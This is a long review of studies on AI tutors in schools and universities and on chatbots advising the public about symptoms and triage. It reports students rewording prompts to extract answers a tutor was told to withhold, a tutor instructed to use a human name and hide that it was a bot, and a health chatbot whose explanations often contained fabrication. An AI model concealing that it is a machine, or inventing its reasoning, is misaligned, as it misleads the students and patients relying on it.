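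| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor, mainly for explanations | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| To write for the student | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays, but their advantage had gone a week later. The Turkish classes showed a similar pattern. However, only about six students, 9 per cent of the AI users, used AI this way, and they had chosen to do so. Their later test result is too imprecise to distinguish a loss from a gain. The finding would carry little weight on its own, but it agrees with other studies.

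### Why both results can be right

Chance alone probably doesn't explain both a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in Turkey and a gain of about the same size at Middlebury. Contractor and Reyes offer a model in which AI has two effects on learning. It can tutor students, which makes each minute of reading and searching more productive, but it can also write for them, which removes their reason to do the work because their own effort no longer improves the essay. The overall result depends on which effect is larger.

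Most students in Turkey wanted the answer. At Middlebury, 56 per cent of the students with access to AI asked it to explain something, and 29 per cent asked it to draft text. The Middlebury students also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

The tasks encourage these different uses. A student who copies the equation of a line skips the procedure that the exam will test, whereas one who asks how carbon capture works has to read the explanation to use it, and the test covers its content. Accuracy probably helped too, because GPT-4o could explain well-documented topics far more reliably than GPT-4 could solve the Turkish problems. The students also differed. Those at Middlebury were adults with high admission-test scores, and more than 80 per cent of students on their campus already used AI. On average, those with access thought that AI had raised their later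 test score by 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. Nobody seems to have given both kinds of task to the same students, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

Harm is not the usual result in experiments like this. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that tested students without help after they had learned with AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. In six experiments, researchers steered some learners toward working with an AI tool instead of handing work over to it, which raised later scores in four of the six by about 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

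Both main trials also fixed the time available, whereas a student at home can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as students without it did equally well on the exam. The Middlebury result may therefore be too optimistic for ordinary homework.

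### What students ask for when they can choose

In surveys, many students disapprove of a tutor that gives answers. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) asked 330 students which kinds of support they wanted, and only 3.0 per cent chose being told the correct answer. In written replies, more than half of the students said an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

Programming students seem less strict. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68 per cent of students preferred direct help to indirect hints, compared with 38 per cent of educators. But when students were asked to choose the most help a tool should ever give, they most often chose structured guidance, short of a complete solution. Students who want direct help with an error message are also asking for less than students who want finished homework, so the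 two surveys' findings differ less than the percentages suggest.

In chat logs, however, students often avoided guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI systems. Students ignored guidance 49.0 per cent of the time, reworded their question to get around it 20.8 per cent of the time and directly requested the answer 18.3 per cent of the time. During assessment periods, they shifted from exploring topics toward extracting answers. Students who sincerely want a tutor that withholds answers may not want one just before a deadline.

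Students can also get a chatbot to break its instructions by asking repeatedly. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied a university course on mathematical proof that used a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to give only partial hints. Of the 106 students whose conversations the researchers classified, 51 opened at least one conversation by asking for an answer or a full solution. When one student answered a guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", the chatbot gave the next step. The student then wrote "Tell me the answer", and the chatbot gave the factorization that the proof needed.

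OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer study modes, in which their chatbots ask questions and give hints. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms. None of the three companies seems to have published figures on how many students turn these modes on, or how many turn them off when they want an answer.

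The nearest evidence comes from a university course assistant with separate modes for general questions, homework and practice. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that students used practice mode least and that 54 per cent of conversations took place in homework mode, where the software tried to avoid giving direct answers. But the software prompted students to switch modes when it detected homework questions, so the figure does not show that they preferred hints.

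Turning on a study mode may not be enough either. *TeachLM* (2025) describes informal manual tests of all three. ChatGPT's version still gave away answers with little prompting. Google's and Anthropic's versions repeatedly rephrased the question for a confused student without finding out what the student didn't understand. The companies have since released newer models.

Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team agrees students can use standard ChatGPT just to get answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train the study behaviour into its main models. That might reach students who would never choose a study mode, but when someone asks for the equation of a line, the model would have to distinguish a student with homework from an engineer who just needs the equation.

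### When hints stop working

A rule against giving answers leaves open what a tutor should do when a student remains stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) replayed 150 moments at which chemistry students got stuck, using different prompts. The model gave the answer in 50.7 per cent of its replies under a plain tutoring prompt, but asked a follow-up question every time under a prompt that forbade direct answers.

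Asking another question is often the wrong response. In 1,260 real sessions with a more carefully designed GPT-4o tutor, questions helped most when a student first got stuck and less with every further turn. After one of the tutor's prepared questions had failed, students answered correctly on the next turn in 28.1 per cent of cases when the tutor repeated it, and in 39.8 per cent when it addressed their error. The researchers did not assign these responses at random, and some errors may have been easier to address. Still, students who quit early had often gone over the same questions about concepts repeatedly without reaching the calculation.

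Another option is to require an attempt before giving any help. In the proof course, students also had a feedback tool that commented on their written proofs after they submitted them. Among 153 students, a randomly chosen group got early access to both this tool and the chatbot. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, but on the next exam the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. After everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower exam scores.

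Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their evidence does not quite support this, because the randomized comparison tested both tools together and students chose which one to use. Less confident students also sent more messages, so heavy use may partly reflect who was already struggling. Requiring an attempt is easy to implement and seems sensible, but researchers still need to test whether it raises exam scores. Other developers have given teachers a larger role in the tutoring, as in the LearnLM trial and a trial at 19 universities.

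## Tutors supervised or designed by teachers

Teachers can control an AI tutor by checking its messages before students see them, or by writing its instructions. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested the first method in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in teaching, and Eedi runs an online mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools used the platform in their lessons, with 17 qualified teachers on call as online tutors.

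Eedi divides mathematics into short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception, so a student's choice suggests what went wrong. In the trial, students got help when they answered a unit's first question wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint and 74 to get tutoring by text chat. For each tutoring session, the platform then chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor read every draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. The same students had both kinds of session, so differences between students are unlikely to explain a difference between the two.

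### Success on the next topic

The table gives success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

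Both kinds of tutoring were far better than hints at getting students past a mistake. Only the last row gives much evidence of learning, because it shows how students did on a new topic without help. Students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on this measure than those with human tutors, but the 95 per cent interval (−1.4 to 12.4) includes zero. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6 per cent.

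The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than that. The 704 observations behind the comparison come from at most 74 students, and the analysis apparently treats each student's repeated answers as independent. It also includes only sessions after which the student reached the next unit on the same day, about 75 per cent of human sessions and 70 per cent of LearnLM sessions. If the LearnLM sessions took longer and only quicker students had time to go on, the comparison would favour LearnLM slightly. Supervised LearnLM seems to have been about as good as a human tutor typing alone, and possibly better.

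The trial did not test LearnLM alone. *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University's SCALE education initiative, nevertheless concludes that AI can be "a reliable instructional tool on its own". Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, but a typical session had about eight messages, so tutors changed about two of them. Nobody knows how students would have done with the original drafts.

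Approval is also a fairly weak test of quality. Approving a draft is quicker than rewriting it, and other students may be waiting, so tutors may have sent some messages they considered merely good enough. The researchers report no harmful content and only five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another contained a stray word in Chinese characters. But these errors were found in a review of the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count would miss any error in a draft that a tutor had approved unchanged.

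Supervision also keeps tutoring expensive. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors handled an average of 3.5 conversations at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it, but each conversation took longer. The estimated cost per session fell only from £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM itself accounted for less than half a penny of that, so a provider that wants cheap tutoring has a reason to remove the supervisor.

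Keeping a human tutor can have benefits, though. Stanford SCALE also describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers the tutor three replies to choose from or edit. Among 1,000 primary-school children, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached 9 points with less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

### Pacing and tone

Tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's drafts. The researchers classified the main reason as pacing in 44.3 per cent of these edits, factual or contextual clarity in 33.6 per cent, and tone or persona in 19.5 per cent. Pacing was the main reason for an edit in about one in nine of all drafts.

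LearnLM's instructions called for a Socratic style, which means teaching through questions. The model often kept asking them after the student had found the right answer. In one case, LearnLM congratulated a student and asked them to explain why the answer was correct. The human tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation, which let the student move on. All five interviewed tutors raised this problem. One imitated a typical student: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another said that frustrated students "lost complete interest in the question".

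This looks like a mismatch between a design aimed at understanding and students who thought they were finished once they had the right answer. It is less clear whether those students needed more questions. After one wrong answer, a student who guesses among the three remaining options will be right a third of the time, so a further question can help check whether the student understands. When a student knew the answer, Eedi's instructions allowed either returning the student to the lesson or digging deeper in case the student had guessed. LearnLM seems to have dug deeper more often than tutors thought wise. The tutors were experienced, but the trial did not randomize their edits, so it cannot show whether letting students go helped them learn or only kept them happy.

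The edits to tone are easier to explain. One tutor said that LearnLM's emojis came across "as a bit fake" and that students noticed, but the model's instructions had asked for "a creative variety of emojis". Another tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it received no record of earlier sessions. A developer could fix both problems quickly. Judging when a bored 14-year-old has had enough is much harder, because it depends on what the student knows and how much patience they have left.

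These edits reflect what tutors believed students wanted or needed. The students themselves provided little evidence. Only 27 answered the final survey, and they rated the helpfulness of tutoring at 3.9 out of 5 and of hints at 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tutors complained less about the questions themselves. All five praised them, and three said they had learned from them. One used to try to identify a student's misconception herself but now saw the value of asking, "Okay, what made you think that was the answer?" If tutors also began asking such questions in the sessions they ran alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

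### Authority and the withheld answer

Some of the impatience on Eedi might come from students who would let a teacher, but not a machine, withhold an answer or ask one more question. This would fit the survey by Reinecke and colleagues, in which people wanted a student and an AI teacher to have equal authority.

That is an inference, and the LearnLM trial gives it little support. The researchers had told students that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in every session. LearnLM was instructed to use a human name and not to let students know it was a bot. Students who thought they were talking to a person could hardly have been rejecting a machine's authority. They may just have wanted to finish, as students do with human teachers.

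The design relied on human authority. The sample replies for rude students included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person and a warning that the tutor would tell their teacher. This was more or less true because a tutor read every message, but it would be a lie in an unsupervised product, and students who found out would have good reason to take the product less seriously. To test the inference directly, researchers could send students identical messages, tell a random half that a machine wrote them, and measure how long each group kept answering.

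Another approach is to give students their own reason to accept guidance. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried this with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. The students used a practice platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a random half also got an AI tutor designed to avoid giving answers. Separately, some students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Under this rule, copying one answer doesn't help much, because students still have to get the other questions right. The rule also determines when a student has done enough, so the tutor no longer has to insist on more practice.

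Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes, especially under the three-in-a-row rule. A week later, students who had both the rule and the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first practised topic than students who had only the rule. That difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that the combination helped students remember more. The rule alone produced no clear gain.

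Making students wait for help can also reduce the benefit of a tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor available throughout, or with an AI tutor available only after a period of independent reading. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. This result counts against assuming that stricter tutors are better, although delaying all help differs from withholding answers, because a student whose tutor only withholds answers can still ask what a paragraph means.

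### When a student stays stuck

On Eedi, a human could step in when the questions stopped helping, but the chemistry tutor studied by Ahtisham and colleagues had no such supervisor. It helped students at a US university plan their solutions to assigned problems. Its designers instructed it never to solve the problem and to adapt to wrong answers by giving increasingly specific hints.

The tutor adapted its replies to the kind of difficulty a student had. When one student thought the average atomic mass of a mixture of two cobalt isotopes would be greater than the mass of either, the tutor explained that a weighted average must lie between the two and then asked how to use that fact. In a sample of 150 difficulties, students who sounded unsure usually got confirmation or further explanation, while those who asked for help most often got one of the tutor's prepared questions. The tutor used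 51 different combinations of moves in this sample, compared with three for a model told only to guide students without giving answers. Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, because the tutor ran on GPT-4o and the comparison model was the newer GPT-5.6.

The tutor was worse at detecting that its approach had failed. When a student was stuck after a prepared question, the tutor gave another prepared question 299 times and a response that mainly addressed the student's error 88 times. Some of these students had asked for help without offering an answer, so there was not always an error to address. Still, the researchers estimate that a prepared question raised the chance of a correct next answer by 20 percentage points when a student first got stuck but by only 3 points at the fourth turn, while the benefit of addressing the error grew from 5 points to 12.

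Students' chances of answering correctly on the next turn also fell, from 39.7 per cent when they first got stuck to 18.8 per cent after six or more turns. This does not prove that the tutor's persistence caused the drop, because students who are still stuck after six turns probably found the problem harder from the start.

Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that a tutor count how many turns a student has been stuck and, as the count rises, move from questions to specific feedback and then to part of the worked solution. This seems a sensible substitute for some of what the Eedi tutors did by intuition, though nobody has yet tested it in a randomized trial. The rule would not help a student who has the right answer and wants to leave, because that student is no longer stuck.

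### Tools that university teachers designed

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, gave teachers control over the AI's design. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, 42 university teachers took part with 55 classes and a total enrolment of 7,200. Most taught applied quantitative subjects such as statistics, optimization and data analysis. Each teacher proposed an AI tool for a class before learning when the class would get it. The researchers then grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would get their tool immediately and which would wait a term.

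With so few classes, chance could easily put the stronger ones in one group. The researchers therefore compared each class with the same teacher's earlier classes in the same course:

effect = (AI classes now − their earlier average) − (waiting classes now − their earlier average)

If exam scores rise 0.4 standard deviations above earlier years in classes with the new tool and 0.1 in classes waiting for it, the estimated effect is 0.3 standard deviations. This comparison removes lasting differences between classes, such as a strict examiner, and changes that affect everyone, such as the release of a better chatbot.

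Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students (interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). The lower figure is safer because the class averages covered everyone enrolled, while the individual data omitted students in the AI classes who had not agreed to share their scores.

The result is promising but not as solid as one would expect from a trial of 7,200 students. The exam analysis covers only 4,768 of them, because the researchers excluded 23 of the 67 classes taught during the trial (counting each term separately). They excluded ten of these because students could have used AI in the exam, which is a good reason but not one they had registered in advance. Teachers also knew which group they were in, and each course used its own exam. About half of the students who gave an informative answer about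 what they liked in the tools mentioned practice and exam preparation, so some of the gain may come from practising questions much like those on the exam.

The researchers detected no change in engagement, which they measured through records such as attendance and homework completion. They also detected no change in satisfaction in the universities' own course evaluations (an estimated −0.11 standard deviations, interval −0.31 to 0.10). In a separate survey, 16 times as many students said the AI tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Only 2,019 of 4,898 students responded to the survey, and students may like a tool without rating the whole course higher.

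Teachers usually gave AI several roles. The table shows how many of 30 classes used each.

| Role or activity | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to the course | 25 | Explains concepts, deadlines and course rules at any hour |
| Socratic coach | 19 | Helps students find errors in their code without writing graded work |
| Study tutor | 18 | Produces new practice problems before an exam |
| Character in a role-play | 8 | Plays a factory owner with a business problem |
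| Simulation or game | 8 | Bargains with AI agents that students have built |
| Prompt for reflection | 6 | Connects the course to a student's career goals |
| Exercise in checking AI | 5 | Gives students work in which to look for mistakes |

The role-plays avoid some of the awkwardness of a tutor that knows the answer and won't tell. One teacher built a business owner who does not know the company's profit and complains that the company could run better. The character does not give the solution because a real client would not have one, and students have to ask about prices and costs and work out the objective themselves. This may make the role-play easier to accept, although Li and colleagues had too few classes to compare the effects of different roles.

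Some tools did not work as teachers intended. One teacher wanted a chatbot that would discuss a business case without answering the discussion questions. It kept giving details and answers after several revisions of its instructions, and the teacher abandoned it. Another teacher found that most students used a chatbot only to solve quizzes, rather than to ask the more sophisticated questions the teacher had hoped for. In about the fifth week, the teacher blocked it from giving quiz answers, and students then used it less. This fits the idea that students lose interest in a tutor that refuses their requests, but it is only one class, and the teacher may have removed the only use most students had for the tool.

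Use was uneven elsewhere too. One teacher found that few students used the tools until doing so earned them course points. Another found that students used their own AI tools for weekly assignments and the teacher's version mainly for practice exams.

### Whether local design explains the gain

Li and colleagues attribute their result to local design. They argue that earlier trials imposed a standard tool, whereas their teachers could use what they knew about their own students. This explanation is plausible. One teacher revised a chatbot after most classes to clear up points that had confused students, and the teacher whose case chatbot didn't follow instructions could withdraw it. A company that serves thousands of schools would struggle to do either for a single class.

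However, the trial cannot test this explanation, because no class received a centrally designed tool. It compared using a teacher's tool with going without one, and by 2025 students without one often used ordinary chatbots. The gain suggests that the teachers' tools added something to the AI students already had, but a good centrally designed tutor might have added just as much.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether local design helps. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment gained from ordinary ChatGPT, without any design by a teacher. The average gain in their review of other experiments was 0.19 standard deviations, not far below the 0.26 for class averages in the 19-university trial, so local design may have added little. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that students in England gave better written answers in school science after using Medly,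 a commercial tutor, but this evidence is preliminary because Medly paid for the evaluation and some participants dropped out. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) reports that encouraging students to use an assistant built for a single econometrics course in Chile raised reported use but did not improve their midterm results.

Central and local design also overlap. Researchers built the hint chatbot that Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey, but they used teachers' advice on common mistakes. The university teachers had regular training sessions, sample instructions and a platform that their study's researchers had developed with Google. Teachers in the waiting classes had the same support, so training alone does not explain the difference in exam scores. But a teacher who builds a tutor alone may not get the same result. The participating teachers had also volunteered, and were presumably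 keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

Comparing designs requires a trial in which everyone gets AI. The Hechinger Report describes one in an after-school Python course, where students given problems chosen to suit their level did better on the final exam than students given a fixed sequence. A similar trial could test local design by randomly assigning classes to use their own teacher's tool, a standard tool, or a tool that another teacher had built for the same course, all running on the same model. If the borrowed tools worked as well as the teachers' own, knowledge of particular students would not explain any advantage over the standard tool.

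## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In the trials of supervised and teacher-designed tutors, a professional could correct the AI or rewrite its instructions. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually have to decide what to do with the reply without such help. Triage means judging how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the condition requires, which can delay treatment in an emergency. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the condition requires, which causes needless worry and crowds emergency departments.

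### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what level of care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

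Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the chatbots with no person involved.

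| | Chatbot alone | People with a chatbot | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | about 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, an estimated 47 per cent of the control group did. The difference between the groups in choosing a level of care was too small to distinguish from chance. People in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

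The second row matters more for a patient, because somebody who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage has done the right thing even without knowing its name. The chatbots were right on this measure only 56 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario, so better communication alone would still have left many people with the wrong advice.

The results did not seem to discourage participants from using chatbots. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial were similarly unaware that the ordinary chatbot had not helped them learn.

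The participants were acting as patients, with a written description to consult, and felt no pain or fear, so it is hard to know whether a real patient would describe the problem better or worse.

### How the conversations failed

The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when they had the full scenario, but one came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations with users, depending on the chatbot. At least half of the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their answer.

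To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked information that the chatbot needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

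In the most alarming example, two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room, but suggested that the other might have a migraine and should rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. Asking how the headache began could have corrected this. But a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, so GPT-4o already had enough information to treat this as a possible emergency.

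Other errors had less to do with missing information. Two chatbots focused on a term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another two first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of these were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The conversations gave them no good way to choose. Two users seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

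### Answering and questioning

Doctors ask about the symptoms that matter, so their patients do not need to know which ones those are. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

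General chatbots are designed to answer the message they receive. A user who expects to be questioned, as they would be by a doctor, may type "My head really hurts" and wait. The chatbot then responds to an incomplete description, and the user may mistake its answer for the result of a proper consultation, even though no one has asked the questions a doctor would ask.

This explanation fits the transcripts, but Bean and colleagues did not ask participants what they had expected. Some used the chatbot more like a search engine, asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions. Others may not have known what was important. Questions from the chatbot would probably have helped most of them, whatever they expected.

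The mismatch resembles the one in Turkey, where a chatbot called a tutor did whatever students told it to. A patient probably has less reason than a student to resist a chatbot that leads the conversation, since answering a few questions about a headache is easier than doing algebra. Google's AMIE, which interviews patients before an appointment, is designed to lead in this way.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested the value of having a chatbot question users about their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user, with either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

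Doctors then checked conversations with 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and judged whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions. Accuracy was on average 27.6 per cent higher with the interviewing versions than with the one that let users lead. The model could conduct a useful interview without a script, since its own questions led to 72.1 per cent accuracy and the standard questions to 77.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

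The study used real symptoms, which makes it a useful complement to Bean's. It measured whether the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses was right, but not whether users understood the list or went to the right place for care. It therefore supports having chatbots ask questions to fill in missing information, but doesn't show how to help people choose among five possible diagnoses.

### What ChatGPT Health is for

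On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that lets users upload medical records and connect wellness apps. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, quote another stated purpose, to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is very close to a definition of triage. OpenAI's own health benchmark, HealthBench, also includes emergency referral among its main themes.

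Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes about the same number to ChatGPT Health alone, which looks like a misreading. Breda and colleagues cite an analysis in which only close to 20 per cent of health conversations with AI involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. If that share holds for ChatGPT, several million people a day use it somewhat like a triage nurse.

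AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post for family doctors, describes safer uses, such as explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment. These uses fit OpenAI's disclaimer much better than advising people how soon to see a doctor, which is triage. A disclaimer does little to protect users who follow that advice.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

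Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy and colleagues began to test its triage. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of these 60 cases in 16 forms, for a total of 960 responses. The forms varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

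Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. They considered half of the vignettes clear, with one right answer, and half borderline, with two acceptable answers. The table gives the results for the clear ones.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
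| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

How often ChatGPT Health over-triaged minor problems depended heavily on the information in the prompt. When it had only symptoms and history, which is all most people at home have, 95 per cent of its responses advised people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. When it also had test results, 34 per cent did.

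News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. In 28 of the 33, the patient had an asthma attack that had lasted for hours and only partly responded to an inhaler. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

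The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. All five came from the version with laboratory results that confirmed the condition. ChatGPT Health identified it but treated the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. When given only the symptoms, it recommended the emergency department every time.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health was right in all 128 responses to these cases. Combining them with the original emergency responses would reduce the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 per cent. Neither figure estimates the real rate, because the researchers chose the mixture of cases. The results support the narrower conclusion that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health recognized textbook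 emergencies but could miss ones that were still developing.

### Whether the format caused the failures

Pulse Today, a British medical news site, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model.

The objection about typical use is serious. The prompts set out a patient's history in neat sections, and half of them included laboratory values or other clinical findings. They required ChatGPT Health to give its recommendation as one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The test therefore prevented the behaviour that Breda and colleagues found most useful.

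When reviewers made similar criticisms, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard prompts to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other variations. They also argued that tidy descriptions are the best case for a chatbot, so real conversations would probably go no better.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave the original vignettes to six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families. They also had each vignette rewritten as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and a doctor checked the new wording. The models answered either with a letter or in their own words. The table gives the under-triage rates for the vignettes behind the 52 per cent figure.

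| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Changing only the required answer format more than doubled the apparent failure rate. In the free-text condition with patient-style wording, every answer counted as under-triage recommended care within a day or two, and many were conditional. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. This advice was classified as "within 24–48 hours", but it is far safer than that category implies. The doctor who audited a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

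An earlier version of the paper argued that natural wording largely fixes the triage problem, but the fuller experiment did not support this and the researchers dropped the claim. In one case from their first experiment, three of the five models almost always failed when they had to pick a letter and always succeeded in free text, the opposite of the pattern in the table. So a more natural test will not necessarily make a chatbot look better.

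Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results do not excuse all of its errors. The five patients with confirmed ketoacidosis should have gone to hospital, and the newer models sent a patient with that condition to the emergency department in every format. The researchers' log of the original test lists a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, as the one behind ChatGPT Health, which may explain part of the difference.

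*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health had the highest triage accuracy of the systems compared, 84.6 per cent, but that 69.2 per cent of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. A user who judges the advice by its explanation could therefore be misled even when the advice is right.

### When somebody plays down the symptoms

People often hope that a symptom is nothing, and relatives may encourage that hope. A relative's reassurance is weak evidence about the patient's condition, but ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often when the prompt included it. Among borderline cases, the odds of a change were 11.7 times higher (interval 3.7 to 36.6).

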